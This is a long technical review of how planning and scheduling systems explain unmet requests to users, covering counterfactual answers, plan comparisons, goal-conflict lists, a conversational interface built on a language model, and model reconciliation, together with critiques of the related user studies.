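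Even an input that everyone agrees is relevant may be beyond the user's control. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, Fritz and Bukhsh (2025) explain why an electricity system didn't use a particular generator by finding the smallest change in demand that would have led the system to use it. In one example, a generator stayed off during the morning peak while a more expensive one ran. The cheaper generator would have run if demand at 7:00 had been about 18 megawatts lower, but its owner can't control demand. An engineer or a regulator could infer from this answer that demand was rising too fast for the cheaper generator to follow, but a minimal conflict would probably have included the limit on how quickly that generator can raise its output. Counterfactual answers can also be slow to compute. On the largest network, the exact method finished 162 of 200 questions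 within ten minutes.

Restricting changes to the user's own inputs avoids irrelevant answers, but the user still has to understand those inputs. Korikov and colleagues assume that patients know their acuity scores. Patients who don't would need an explanation of how their score was set, which the planner can't give.

A designer who allows several kinds of change has to decide how to compare them. Raising job A's value by 2 points and shortening it by two hours are both changes of size 2, but one may be impossible and the other easy. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) found in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* that research on action planning has mostly treated changes to the actions, the starting situation and the goals separately, and lacks systematic ways to compare them.

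The most serious objection to a counterfactual about the user's own input is that it leaves out the effect on other people. The user learns that job A would have run at a value of 6, but not that job B or C would have lost its place. Korikov and colleagues count this as an advantage for privacy, and it may be one, but the user can't judge whether her request was reasonable. A later user study compares such answers with ones that mention the effect on others.

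Counterfactual advice can also go out of date as soon as people follow it. Suppose the user raises A's value to 6. The machine still has room for only two of the jobs, so the planner drops C. C's owner asks why, learns that a value of 6 would be enough, and raises it. The planner then drops B, whose owner now needs a value of 7. Each answer was correct when the program gave it, but it assumed that nobody else would change anything. If users can set their own priority values without penalty, these explanations will push the values up without making room for any more jobs.

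## What granting the request would cost everyone else

A user can learn from a counterfactual answer what would have to change about her request, but not who would lose if the planner granted it. A program can identify who would lose by making a second plan that includes the request and comparing it with the first. Khan's satellite scheduler does this for orders that lose to more valuable ones. Lera-Leri and colleagues also enforce the request, but they explain the resulting conflict and don't compare the two plans. When a program compares plans, the reasons it gives are the differences between them, so those reasons depend heavily on which second plan it picks.

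### Two robots and two pallets

Krarup and colleagues developed this kind of explanation for action planning, in which a planner looks for a series of actions that reaches a goal. They set aside 17 of the 168 questions they had collected and sorted the others into seven types:

| Question | Times asked |
|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan, rather than left out? | 75 |
| Why this action at this point, rather than another one? | 35 |
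| Why is this action not in the plan? | 17 |
| Why does this action not come before (or after) that one? | 10 |
| Why is this action outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 |
| Why is this action at this time, rather than a certain amount earlier or later? | 6 |
| Why is this action not used within a certain period? | 2 |

For each type, they worked out how to write the foil into the planning model. In their main example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, move two pallets between six shelves. Only one robot can be at a shelf at a time. A robot must set up a shelf before either robot can put a pallet on it, and can't do this while carrying a pallet. In the first plan, which takes 20 minutes, Tom sets up two shelves and Jerry moves both pallets. Tom stops at shelf 6, where pallet 2 is, so a user asks why Tom doesn't load it.

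The program adds a fact to the model, that Tom has loaded pallet 2 at shelf 6. The fact is false at the start, only that action makes it true, and the goal now requires it. To keep an action out of a given period, the program adds a fact that is true at the start and that the action makes false during that period, and the goal requires the fact to be true at the end. The planner doesn't need to change, because it receives only a slightly different problem.

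The second plan takes 23.5 minutes. The user sees both plans side by side, with colours for actions that are new, missing or at a different time. She can see that Tom now goes back to shelf 6 for the pallet and that Jerry gets there 11 minutes later. The colours don't show how these two changes are connected. Jerry can't set off for shelf 6 until Tom has loaded the pallet there and reached the next shelf, but the user has to work this out from the times.

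She can then ask about the second plan, and so on. But if the planner finds no second plan, there is nothing to compare the first plan with, and Krarup and colleagues leave such cases unexplained. A minimal conflict would be useful in those cases.

The second plan can also include the enforced action without putting it to any use. When the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner returns a 23-minute plan in which Tom sets it up and nobody uses it. The extra three minutes are the time taken by a pointless detour, not by whatever the user had in mind. The researchers tried requiring the action to contribute to a goal, but in the new plan Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again, which meets the requirement and makes no more sense. The problem is less serious when the request is for a job on a machine or a desk on Thursday, because the user wants the thing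 itself and not something it leads to.

Sometimes the plan that grants the request is better than the original. Finding the best plan is often too hard for this type of planner, so it returns the best one it has found within a time limit. The researchers tested their method with 840 randomly generated questions about standard planning problems, and the planner ran out of time on 86 of them. One question about a problem with trucks and crates led to a plan that took 171 units of time instead of 256, so the right answer to "why not?" was that the user had found an improvement. With an approximate planner, a worse second plan doesn't prove that the request makes things worse, because the planner may not have found a good plan that includes it.

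In their second user study, 20 volunteers questioned the warehouse plan for as long as they found it useful. Ten had the coloured comparison, and the other ten saw the two plans without colours or highlighted costs. Those with the colours asked 5.1 questions on average, and those without asked 3.7. The median rating for the explanations was 4 out of 5 with the colours and 3 without. The difference may well be real, but the reported p-value, about one in ten million, looks too small for 20 people. The test could have treated each person's ratings of several statements as independent evidence.

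The study shows that highlighting helps people who already have two plans to compare. It doesn't show that comparing plans works better than another kind of explanation, because every participant got a second plan. Several participants wanted more than a list of differences. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else", and another would have preferred a sentence.

### Alice's bed or Bob's

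Zehtabi and colleagues, several of whom also worked on EXPRES, applied the same idea to plans that divide something among several people. Their method, CMAoE, works with MILPs, so a solver can find the best second plan and prove it is the best. The method assumes the request is possible.

Their example is a shared storage room. Each person has some items and gives each of them a value, and the planner chooses the items with the highest total value that fit. Alice asks why her bed isn't in the room. The program requires the bed to be included and changes the objective to

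maximise α × (total value of the stored items) − β × (number of changes)

where α and β are weights that the designer chooses. To count the changes, the program needs to compare each new decision with the old one. Let x be 1 if an item was in the room in the first plan and 0 if not, and let x′ be the same for the second plan. The program adds a variable z for each item, with the constraints

x′ − x ≤ z and x − x′ ≤ z

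If the item stays in or out, both left-hand sides are 0, so z can be 0. If the item moves in or out, one of them is 1, so z must be at least 1. Each unit of z lowers the score by β, so the solver keeps each z as small as possible, and the sum of the z variables equals the number of changes.

The extra z variables are optional for yes-or-no decisions. The old plan is known, so the change is 1 − x′ for an item that was in the room and x′ for an item that wasn't. The z variables become necessary when a decision is an amount, such as hours of work.

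Suppose the only difference between the plans is that Alice's bed, worth 2, replaces Bob's, worth 4. The program can give a short explanation, that storing Alice's bed would reduce the total value by 2. It can also give a full explanation that lists the change for each person, with Alice's bed adding 2 and the loss of Bob's subtracting 4. From the full explanation, Alice learns that her bed would replace Bob's and that he values his more. She also learns how much he values it, which he may not want her to know. The researchers leave privacy to future work.

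The full list can omit part of the loss. In this example, the total also includes points for fairness, equal to the number of items stored for the person with the fewest. If Bob is that person, losing his bed removes another point, and the total falls by 3. The changes in the list add up to a loss of 2, because the fairness points don't belong to anybody's item. The researchers left fairness out of the storage problem in their experiments, so the lists there account for the whole loss.

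### A better second plan or a shorter explanation

The weights determine what kind of second plan the user sees. If α is much larger than β, the solver looks for the plan with the highest total value that includes the request, and breaks ties by the fewest changes. If β is much larger, it looks for the plan with the fewest changes that includes the request, and breaks ties by total value.

The storage problem in the user studies shows the difference. Seven people share a room with 55 units of space, and the best plan fills it completely. One of them, Tal, has stored only a computer and a fan and asks about his bed, which takes up 25 units. The researchers used the setting that puts value first. In their second plan, these items make way for the bed:

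| Person | Items removed | Space freed | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tal | computer, fan | 4 | 2 |
| Dagan | lamp | 2 | 1 |
| Gefen | chair | 4 | 4 |
| Aviv | clothes | 3 | 2 |
| Ziv | fridge, table | 12 | 8 |

Removing seven items worth 17 points and adding a bed worth 4 lowers the total by 13. A slightly shorter explanation removes only six items: the table, the fridge, the clothes, both stored chairs and any one small item. This also frees 25 units, but one of the chairs belongs to Noam, who loses nothing in the published plan. This version must lower the total by more than 13, because otherwise the solver would have chosen it for having fewer changes. If it lowers the total by d points more than the published plan does, the solver switches to it once β is more than d times α.

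The choice also affects what the explanation proves. With value first, 13 is the smallest possible loss from any plan that includes the bed. With changes first, the reported loss may be larger than necessary, and the user may think her request is more harmful than it is. A program could avoid this by reporting the smallest possible loss alongside the shorter list, though that figure wouldn't match the loss from the listed changes.

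Zehtabi and colleagues compared the two settings on 100 questions in each of four kinds of problem: storage, sharing out tasks, seating wedding guests and planning delivery routes. They conclude that the results mostly differ little, but the choice of weights often matters. By their count, the two settings came within 30 per cent of each other on both the loss and the number of changes for only 189 of the 400 questions. The figure was 77 out of 100 for storage, but 30 for tasks and 33 for routes.

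Neither setting determines which people appear in the list when several second plans are equally good, for example when job A could displace either B or C. The researchers would like to show users several of these plans in the future.

The program in *Modeling and generating user-centered contrastive explanations* (Lerouge, Gicquel and colleagues, 2024) stays even closer to the original plan. It uses 16 question templates to answer questions about schedules for employees who travel between tasks, and it checks only small changes, mostly to one person's day. If someone asks why Ellen doesn't do task 27 just after task 17, the answer is that she would finish it at 4:37 p.m. at the earliest, and the task isn't available after 3:00 p.m. This rules out that one change, but not a schedule that rearranges the rest of her day or gives some of her tasks to a colleague. If a small change would improve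 the schedule, the answer is that the user was right. For 13 of the templates, every answer took less than four seconds. For the three that allow the program to reorder a whole day, between 9 and 30 per cent of the answers weren't ready within 15 seconds.

### A deliberately bad result

To find out how people react to CMAoE's explanations, Zehtabi and colleagues asked 207 computer science students to imagine that they had received a poor result from a plan. In the storage problem, they played Tal, who valued all his belongings at 15 points but the stored ones at only 2. They rated their satisfaction with the result and their wish to complain about it, both from 1 to 5, then read one of three answers and rated both again. The first answer was "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". The short answer to Tal was "Total utility would decrease", without a figure. The full answer said that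 total utility would decrease by 13 and included a table of the items.

Each cell below gives the mean satisfaction, followed by the mean wish to complain.

| Problem | Before any answer | After the apology | After the short answer | After the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1.52 / 4.32 | 1.58 / 4.11 | 2.20 / 3.79 | 2.77 / 2.97 |
| Sharing out tasks | 1.79 / 3.82 | 1.63 / 4.00 | 2.70 / 2.67 | 2.59 / 2.89 |
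| Wedding seating | 1.14 / 4.42 | 1.40 / 4.15 | 2.18 / 3.77 | 2.54 / 3.42 |
| Delivery routes | 2.14 / 3.89 | 2.04 / 3.64 | 2.63 / 3.29 | 2.92 / 2.85 |

People who rate the same thing twice may change their answer just because they think they should. The apology controls for this. The group that read it also gave two ratings and hardly changed them, so the larger changes in the other groups must come from what they read. Average satisfaction still never reached 3, the middle of the scale, which is reasonable because an explanation doesn't give Tal any more space.

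The researchers conclude that people prefer more detail. Their results support this for seating and routes, where participants were clearly more satisfied with the full explanation than with the short one. The difference was small for storage and tasks, and for tasks, participants were slightly happier with the result after reading the short explanation than after the full one. The researchers suggest that the storage and task problems are simpler, so readers need less help.

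The success of the short answer is more surprising. "Total utility would decrease" is true of every refused request that would make the plan worse, and it contains nothing about beds or storage. Yet the people who read it were noticeably more satisfied than those who got the apology. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes earlier research by Langer and colleagues, who found that people notice when they get no explanation but may accept one with hardly any information. Langer and colleagues also proposed that people look at the content more carefully when they have cause to. Tal's bad result would be such a cause, which may be why the apology didn't work. The short answer at least gave a reason for the refusal.

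The full answer doesn't mention that Tal's bed takes up almost half the room, which a friend explaining the refusal would probably point out. The table shows what would have to go, but Tal has to look up the size of the bed and make the connection himself, much like the user who compares the two warehouse plans. The loss of 13 is also a net figure, because Tal would gain 2 points from having the bed while the other four people in the table would lose 15 between them. If the aim is to show him how much everyone else would lose, 15 is the better figure.

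### Compared with counterfactual answers

A second study, with 40 computer science students and graduates, compared CMAoE's full explanations with counterfactual explanations from Korikov and Beck's method. It covered only the storage and wedding seating problems. The counterfactual method can't handle the task problem, and for delivery routes it would have produced advice to change the distances on the map.

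For storage, CMAoE did clearly better than the counterfactual explanations on most measures. The average wish to complain fell from 4.42 to 3.05 with CMAoE, but only to 3.81 with the counterfactual explanations. Participants also rated CMAoE significantly higher on all seven statements about explanation quality. For example, the average score for understanding how the planner works was 3.95 with CMAoE and 2.67 with the counterfactual explanations. Satisfaction with the result rose from 1.37 to 2.68 with CMAoE and to 2.19 with the counterfactual explanations. Zehtabi and colleagues take this as confirmation that CMAoE improves satisfaction more, but they found no significant difference (p = 0.2).

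Storage is a hard case for counterfactual answers. Granting Tal's request would lower the total by 13, so if only the value of the bed could change, it would have to rise from 4 to 17 for a tie, but the values in these experiments ran from 1 to 5. Such an answer shows Tal how far his request was from being granted, but he can't act on it.

For wedding seating, none of the differences between the two methods was significant. Average satisfaction fell slightly, from 3.23 to 3.09 after CMAoE's explanations and to 3.00 after the counterfactual ones, but these changes could be due to chance. Satisfaction also started much higher than in the first study, where it was 1.14, so the guests in this scenario had less to be unhappy about. Explanations may help most when people are very dissatisfied to begin with.

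### Does a good explanation stop people complaining?

People in the second study liked their wedding seats no better after reading either kind of explanation, but their average wish to complain fell from 3.27 to about 2.6. Perhaps they believed that a complaint would be unfair to others, or that it wouldn't work. The study had no group that got only an apology, so it's also possible that any answer would have had this effect.

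Zehtabi and colleagues treat a weaker wish to complain as a sign of success, and it is one for an organisation that has to deal with the complaints. But people also use explanations to decide whether to complain and what to say. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of what people want from automated decisions, one participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another pointed out that an explanation might show there was no reason to appeal. A good explanation should therefore reduce complaints about correct refusals and increase complaints about mistaken ones.

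The two studies could test only half of this, because the plans were the best possible under the planner's objective. Tal would have been wrong to claim that the planner had overlooked a better plan, but he could still have complained about the objective. Ziv has five items in the room and Tal has two, and this version of the planner gives no points for fairness. The full explanation makes such a complaint easier because it shows that Ziv would lose the most if Tal's bed were added to the room.

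A better test would mix correct refusals with faulty ones, for example by entering the wrong size for Tal's bed, and measure whether people complain only about the faulty ones. The second study came a little closer by asking participants whether the explanations gave them what they needed to decide whether to complain. For storage, the average rating was 3.58 for CMAoE and 2.48 for the counterfactual answers. But these ratings record only participants' impressions. As in the EXPRES study, they couldn't check the main claim, here the loss of 13, because they saw only Tal's values.

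## A parent's afternoon: which goals cannot be met together

Comparing two plans shows the drawbacks of one particular alternative. If the planner could grant a request in many ways, some of the differences between the plans may have nothing to do with the request. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, avoid this by looking for what all the alternatives have in common. When a user asks why a plan doesn't meet one of her goals, their program returns other goals that no plan can meet together with that goal.

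They developed the method for oversubscription planning, where the available time, fuel or money is not enough to meet every goal. As with the two warehouse robots, a plan is a sequence of actions. Each action is possible only in certain situations, and it changes the situation for the next one. Some goals may be compulsory, but the planner has to leave out some of the others.

Usually each optional goal has a value, and the planner looks for the plan with the highest total value. Eifler and colleagues leave the values out because they think people often can't state them in advance. They assume a user works out what she wants by trying plans. She picks the goals she insists on, gets a plan that meets them, and asks about the goals it misses. The explanation should help her choose better when she picks again.

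### Shopping, dinner and a match

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) describe the current form of the method in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match are both in the evening, so she can't do both. The only minimal conflict is {cooking, match}, and the minimal corrections are {cooking} and {match}. Shopping is in none of these sets because she can combine it with either.

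The members of a conflict are now goals, whereas in the workshop they were constraints. Closing times and the number of seats in the car are a fixed part of the problem, so they never appear as reasons. Otherwise the logic is the same, and the minimal corrections are still the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts.

Suppose the current plan includes shopping and the match. The parent can ask four questions about dinner:

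| Question | What the program looks up | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is dinner not in the plan? | conflicts between dinner and goals the plan meets | {match} | it conflicts with the match |
| What if I insist on dinner? | the same | {match} | you could no longer go to the match |
| Can I cook dinner? | the same | {match} | no |
| How can I cook dinner? | corrections that keep dinner | {match} | give up the match |

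For the first three questions, the program takes every minimal conflict made up of cooking and goals the plan already meets, and removes cooking from it. For the fourth, it takes every minimal correction that doesn't contain cooking, and removes any goals the plan doesn't meet, since giving those up loses nothing. In both cases it then discards any set that contains another set on the list.

An empty list of conflicts means that the goal is compatible with everything the plan already meets. If the plan included only the match and the parent asked about shopping, she would learn that she can add it without giving anything up. If she insists on both dinner and the match, no plan exists. She can then ask why, which returns the conflict, or how to make a plan possible, which returns the two corrections. Fouilhé and colleagues collected these types of question by interviewing future users of a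 planning system at a manufacturing company.

The template's answer to "can I?" is "It is not possible" both when dinner would displace the match and when no plan could include dinner at all. The researchers chose this reading of the question because human planners answering such questions never considered giving up a goal the plan already met. But a parent who would happily skip the match might read the answer and give up on dinner.

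### Two obstacles or two options

"Why not?" and "how?" seem interchangeable in this example because the answer to both is the match. They differ when there are more conflicts. The researchers' instructions for a language model include an example in which a parent asks for seven activities, five of which appear in these minimal conflicts:

| | Goals that no plan can meet together |
|---|---|
| 1 | Alice's basketball, Alice hanging out with friends, laundry |
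| 2 | Alice hanging out with friends, cooking lunch |
| 3 | laundry, cooking lunch |
| 4 | Alice's basketball, cooking lunch |
| 5 | Alice's homework, Alice hanging out with friends |

Suppose the current plan includes basketball, homework and laundry but not lunch, and Alice asks why she can't hang out with her friends. Conflict 2 doesn't matter because the plan doesn't include lunch. Conflicts 1 and 5 give two reasons, {basketball, laundry} and {homework}. These are separate obstacles, and the family has to deal with both. The answer to "how?" also has two sets, {homework, basketball} and {homework, laundry}, but these are options, and dropping the goals in either one is enough. If Alice mistakes the obstacles for options and drops only her homework, she will ask for a new plan and find that she still can't go.

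A conflict with three or more members can confuse people in another way. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, a 2021 workshop paper by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, reports that three participants weren't sure whether meeting one goal in a conflict excluded just one of the others or all of them. The paper's answer is all of them, but this is true only in the sense that the goals can't all be met together. The conflict is minimal, so giving up any one member resolves it. In conflict 1, Alice could go out and still play basketball if the laundry waited.

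### Finding every conflict

The deletion filter stops after finding one conflict, but answering the questions above requires all of them. With a complete list, a program can answer any of these questions without running the planner again, because a set of goals is achievable exactly when it contains none of the listed conflicts.

The first method that Eifler and colleagues published starts with all the goals and removes them step by step. For the parent, it first runs the planner on shopping, cooking and the match together, and no plan exists. It then tests the three pairs. Shopping fits with either of the others, but cooking and the match don't fit together. Finally, it tests cooking and the match separately, and each is possible. A set of goals that can't be met together is a minimal conflict if removing any one goal makes the rest achievable. The pair {cooking, match} meets this condition,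 but the full set of three doesn't because it contains a pair that fails.

The method can also work upwards from the empty set, which is quicker when only a few goals fit together. Either way, the number of subsets doubles with each added goal. Nineteen goals have 524,288 subsets, and each test may be a hard planning problem. The researchers reduced the work by reusing information about dead ends from earlier tests.

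Later in 2020, Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues presented a better method in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*. Their program searches the possible situations once instead of restarting the planner for every set of goals. It explores the situations that a plan could reach within its budget, keeps a list of the largest combinations of goals it has seen, and skips any situation that can't lead to a new combination. For the parent, the final list is {shopping, cooking} and {shopping, match}. The goals missing from each combination form a minimal correction, {match} or {cooking}, and the only minimal set that contains a goal from each correction is {cooking, match}.

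The paper describes a shortcut for this last step, in which the program adds one more goal to each of the largest combinations and keeps the smallest results. In this example, the shortcut would return all three goals, which is not a minimal conflict. *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, by Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann, describes a version that works, which builds up sets of goals from small to large and checks each one against the list of largest combinations.

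The new method was clearly faster on 1,517 problems adapted from planning competitions, with a limit of 30 minutes each. When the budget was a quarter of the smallest budget known to be enough for every goal, it found all the conflicts in 1,189 problems, compared with 1,026 for the best version of the old method. With three quarters of that amount, it finished only 745, because a larger budget lets the planner reach more situations.

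Goals can also concern the course of a plan, not only its result. The parent might want to do the shopping before going to her sports session, or never have grandma and a friend in the car together. The program adds a fact to the model for each such wish, as the warehouse robots' program does. The wish can then appear in a conflict like any other goal.

### Choosing what to show

A complete list of conflicts is often too long to read. One competition problem had 3,060 conflicts. In the 2026 user study, 19 goals produced 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. An answer is shorter because it leaves out conflicts that involve other goals the plan doesn't meet, but it can still contain several sets.

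This bothered even experts. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, had six planning researchers try the first version of their tool, and all six wanted clearer answers, especially when there were several conflicts. One suggested mentioning only the goals the user had insisted on and leaving out any others the plan happened to meet. That would shorten the answers, but a user may want to keep a goal that was met by chance.

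A program could also show the conflict with the fewest goals, or choose one by using a ranking, as QuickXplain does. Weights would work too, as they do for logic puzzles, but the user would first have to state the preferences she is supposed to be discovering.

Sometimes a summary is better than any selection of conflicts. In a problem based on the card game FreeCell, the planner could finish any two of the four suits but no more, so each of the four possible sets of three suits was a minimal conflict. A user who reads about only one of them may think that those three suits are special. Saying that the planner can finish at most two suits would cover all four conflicts. Eifler and colleagues thought a program should be able to spot such patterns, but left this for future work.

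Summaries can also be wrong. The same 2020 paper has an example with a lift and four passengers, numbered 0 to 3. The minimal conflicts are {0, 1, 3}, {0, 2}, {1, 2} and {2, 3}. To explain why the lift doesn't take passenger 3, the researchers write that it could then take nobody else. But according to their own list, it could take passenger 3 with either 0 or 1. Their answer is correct for passenger 2, so they probably confused the third goal with the passenger numbered 3. If specialists can make this mistake with four short conflicts, it is reasonable to worry that a language model will make similar mistakes when summarising dozens.

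### Why the goals clash

The parent can see from the conflict {cooking, match} that she must choose between the two, but not that the problem is the evening. In the workshop study, one participant wanted to know why so many goals were incompatible with taking grandma shopping. The list of conflicts doesn't show the reason, because it contains only goals.

Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann answer such follow-up questions with the smallest loosening of a time or resource limit that would remove the conflict. In their example, a Mars rover can send data to a satellite only between times 4 and 6, and it can't deliver both soil samples. The conflict would disappear if the window opened three units earlier or closed one unit later. Both changes are minimal because a smaller change to either limit alone would not be enough. For the parent, the answer might be that she could do both if dinner were an hour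 later.

This brings the fixed constraints back into the explanation, much like the counterfactual answers that change a constraint. But removing one conflict doesn't guarantee that all the other goals can still be met. *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025) gives an example in which a rover with 8 units of energy can't deliver both an image of some ice and a sample of rock. With 9 units it can, but only if the scientists give up several other images and samples.

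### With explanations and without

*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether these explanations help people find better plans, using participants recruited online. For each of three planning problems, 50 people could ask why the plan missed a goal and 50 could not. Everyone had up to 30 minutes to try different sets of goals. Each goal was worth points, and participants earned a bonus for plans with a high total.

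| Problem | Goals | Minimal conflicts | Advantage of the group with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent's afternoon | 13 | 25 | significant throughout |
| Delivering packages by truck | 15 | 37 | significant from the 15th minute |
| Collecting data on Mars | 14 | 102 | not significant |

This is better evidence than most studies of explanations provide, because the researchers measured what people achieved as well as what they thought. The people who saw the explanations rated their helpfulness at about 6 out of 7 for each problem. The researchers asked the other group, who had not seen this kind of explanation, what explanations they would have liked, and 16 per cent of the answers were about which goals conflict.

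However, the two groups were not quite comparable. The researchers excluded people who had access to explanations but never asked a question, and reported a dropout rate of 25 per cent among first-time users. The other group had no such test, so it may have kept more people who weren't trying very hard. Many participants returned in the same group for the second and third problems, so this selection probably affected those results too. Some of the advantage may therefore come from differences between the participants rather than from the explanations. Comparing everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they asked anything, would have avoided this.

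The Mars problem had by far the most conflicts, and explanations helped least there. The length of the answers could explain this, but so could the problem itself, which was the least familiar and combined limits on energy, storage and time. People who had used the tool before did better on it than newcomers. The advantage of having explanations was larger among these returning participants, but still not significant.

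### Talking to a language model

Fouilhé and colleagues then tested whether conversation makes the explanations more useful. They used three copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. One suggested up to three questions, one translated the user's question into a formal type and a list of goals, and one turned the resulting conflicts and corrections into a written answer. Only the planner and the conflict program computed which goals could be met together. GPT-4.1-mini received plain lists of goals, unlike the model in the degree planner, which worked from a graph of linked reasons.

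The researchers added the suggested questions after a pilot study in which people struggled to think of any. They had also built a translator that let users add goals in their own words, but they switched it off for the main study so that everyone worked on the same problem.

The problem was to plan a day for a parent and two children, Alice and Bob, when only the parent can drive. The 19 goals included homework, music lessons, housework and a drink with friends. Each was worth between 1 and 3 points, for a total of 37. The best possible plan scored 27 and left out six goals, including the drink, which was one of only five worth 3 points. Starting with the most valuable goals, a fairly common strategy in the earlier study, therefore works poorly on this problem.

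Every goal had a positive value, so the goals missing from the best plan had to form a minimal correction. Otherwise the family could have put one back and scored more. The participants were therefore looking for the correction, out of 313, that gave up the fewest points, which was 10. A program that knew the values could have found it without their help, but the researchers withheld the values from the planner and the language model to imitate a user with preferences that only she knows.

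They divided 131 people between the conversation and a version with fixed questions and template answers. Both groups had 15 minutes.

| | Conversation (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Average time in minutes | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores is not significant. Scores varied so much within each group that a true difference of one point in either direction would also fit these results. People in the conversation group tended to score higher after the same number of attempts, but not significantly so, and the groups' scores did not differ significantly after the same amount of time.

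The clearer result is that people preferred the conversation, rating it significantly higher for helping them improve their plans and for making the task less difficult. This may have little to do with language, though. A suggested question that often appeared was whether any other goals would fit with the current ones. To answer it, the program checked every remaining goal, so the conversation group's 11.4 questions led to an average of 41.7 checks. People with templates had to open each goal and ask about it separately. Adding a button for the same question to the templates, then comparing them with the conversation again, would show how much the conversation itself adds.

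That convenient question can also mislead, because the program checks each goal separately and its answers may not hold for several goals together. Suppose the parent's plan contains only shopping. She could add either dinner or the match, but not both. If the model writes that she can add "dinner and the match", she will reasonably think that she can do both. The results for each goal don't show the conflict, because the plan doesn't yet include the other goal.

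In the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33. The template group showed no such pattern. The researchers take this as a sign that active users gain more from conversation, but people who try harder may both ask more questions and score higher. The 2021 workshop paper, which used template answers, found correlations of about 0.3 in all three of its problems, but its groups of 20 were too small for these to be statistically significant.

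### What nobody checked

The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found that the model had translated 91 correctly, including both the type of question and the goals. Most of the errors were unnecessary requests for clarification, or new questions that the model treated as follow-ups. The second kind is more worrying, because the model then answers without the new results it needs. The 91 per cent figure may also overstate how well the model translates questions that people make up themselves, which are probably harder. Participants took 61.7 per cent of their questions from suggestions that the same model had written with the supported types in mind.

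Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the written answers were correct because they considered this outside the paper's scope. The model is instructed to use only the conflicts and corrections it receives, but nothing checks that it does, so its answers could stray from them, which isn't a risk with the template answers.

People would have caught some mistakes by themselves. If the model wrongly told them that giving up lunch would be enough, they could ask for a plan and see that none existed. The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because someone who reads that two goals can't be met together has no reason to try them and may miss a better plan. A program could catch both kinds of mistake because it already has the full list of conflicts. It only has to check whether the goals in an answer contain a listed conflict, since they can be met together only if they don't.

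## When no plan exists: showing the user the facts they overlooked

People sometimes ask for the impossible because they don't know something the planner has taken into account. In an example from *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019), a woman asks for one taxi for herself and three friends, and the booking system offers two taxis instead. She hasn't heard that the city no longer allows more than two passengers in a taxi. She needs to learn about the new rule. A list of conflicting goals, like the one for the parent's afternoon, wouldn't help her, because she has only one goal.

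Researchers call this kind of explanation model reconciliation. The planner and the user have different models of the task, and the explanation consists of corrections to the user's model. For cases where a plan exists, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines it as a set of corrections that make the planner's best plan also the best plan in the user's model. If no plan exists, the corrections have to show the user that her own idea can't work.

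### A parcel, a locked door and a key

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel from a corridor into an office. The office door is locked, and the only key is in a storeroom off the corridor. The robot can't climb the step at the storeroom's entrance, and it can carry only one thing at a time. Its planner reports that no plan exists, and the user asks why the robot doesn't just take the parcel in.

In Sreedharan and colleagues' method, the planner needs only a list of facts she might have missed, here the lock, the step and the one-item limit. It doesn't need to know what she believes. Leaving a fact out gives a simplified model in which that fact never restricts the robot. The three facts give eight models, from one with none of them to one with all three. Ordered by which facts they include, the models form a lattice.

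| Facts in the model | Is there a plan? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | takes the parcel straight in |
| lock | yes | fetches the key first |
| step | yes | takes the parcel straight in |
| one-item limit | yes | takes the parcel straight in |
| lock, one-item limit | yes | fetches the key, unlocks the door, then returns for the parcel |
| step, one-item limit | yes | takes the parcel straight in |
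| lock, step | no | needs the key but can't enter the storeroom |
| all three | no | needs the key but can't enter the storeroom |

The user expected a plan, so her own model must be one of the six that have one. The program starts from the simplest model and looks for the set of facts that leaves no plan and takes the least effort to explain, which here is the lock and the step.

Facts here are like constraints in a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), so the lock and the step form a minimal set of facts that conflicts with the enforced request. The hitting-set method for logic puzzles could also find this set.

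Starting from the simplest model is safe when the user's beliefs are unknown. If the lock and the step are enough to rule out every plan, they are still enough for someone who already knew about the one-item limit. But a user who already knew about the lock will read about it again. *Why Couldn't You Do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, measured how much longer this makes explanations, using simulated users who were missing randomly chosen facts. In four of five types of planning problem, the average length was the same whether or not the program knew which facts the user was missing. In the fifth, it rose from 12 to 13.

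### The first subgoal out of reach

The user still has to work out why the lock and the step together make the delivery impossible. Model reconciliation normally assumes a perfectly rational user who would see this at once, but *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* acknowledges that people may not. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore add to the explanation a subgoal that the robot can't reach.

The program finds what the user overlooked by using landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan. An impossible task has no plans, so the program goes back to a slightly simpler model that has some. Here, the simpler model leaves out the step at the storeroom. Every plan must then get the robot into the storeroom, get it the key, unlock the office door, and get the parcel inside, in that order. The program puts the step back and tests the landmarks in turn. The first one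 fails, so the user learns that the office is locked and that the storeroom has a step that keeps the robot out.

The program has to test each landmark together with the earlier ones. A robot with a weak battery might be able to reach either the storeroom or the office door, but not one after the other. The program therefore adds facts to the model to record which landmarks the robot has passed, and makes the next landmark the goal. If the robot can reach all the landmarks, the program names the original goal.

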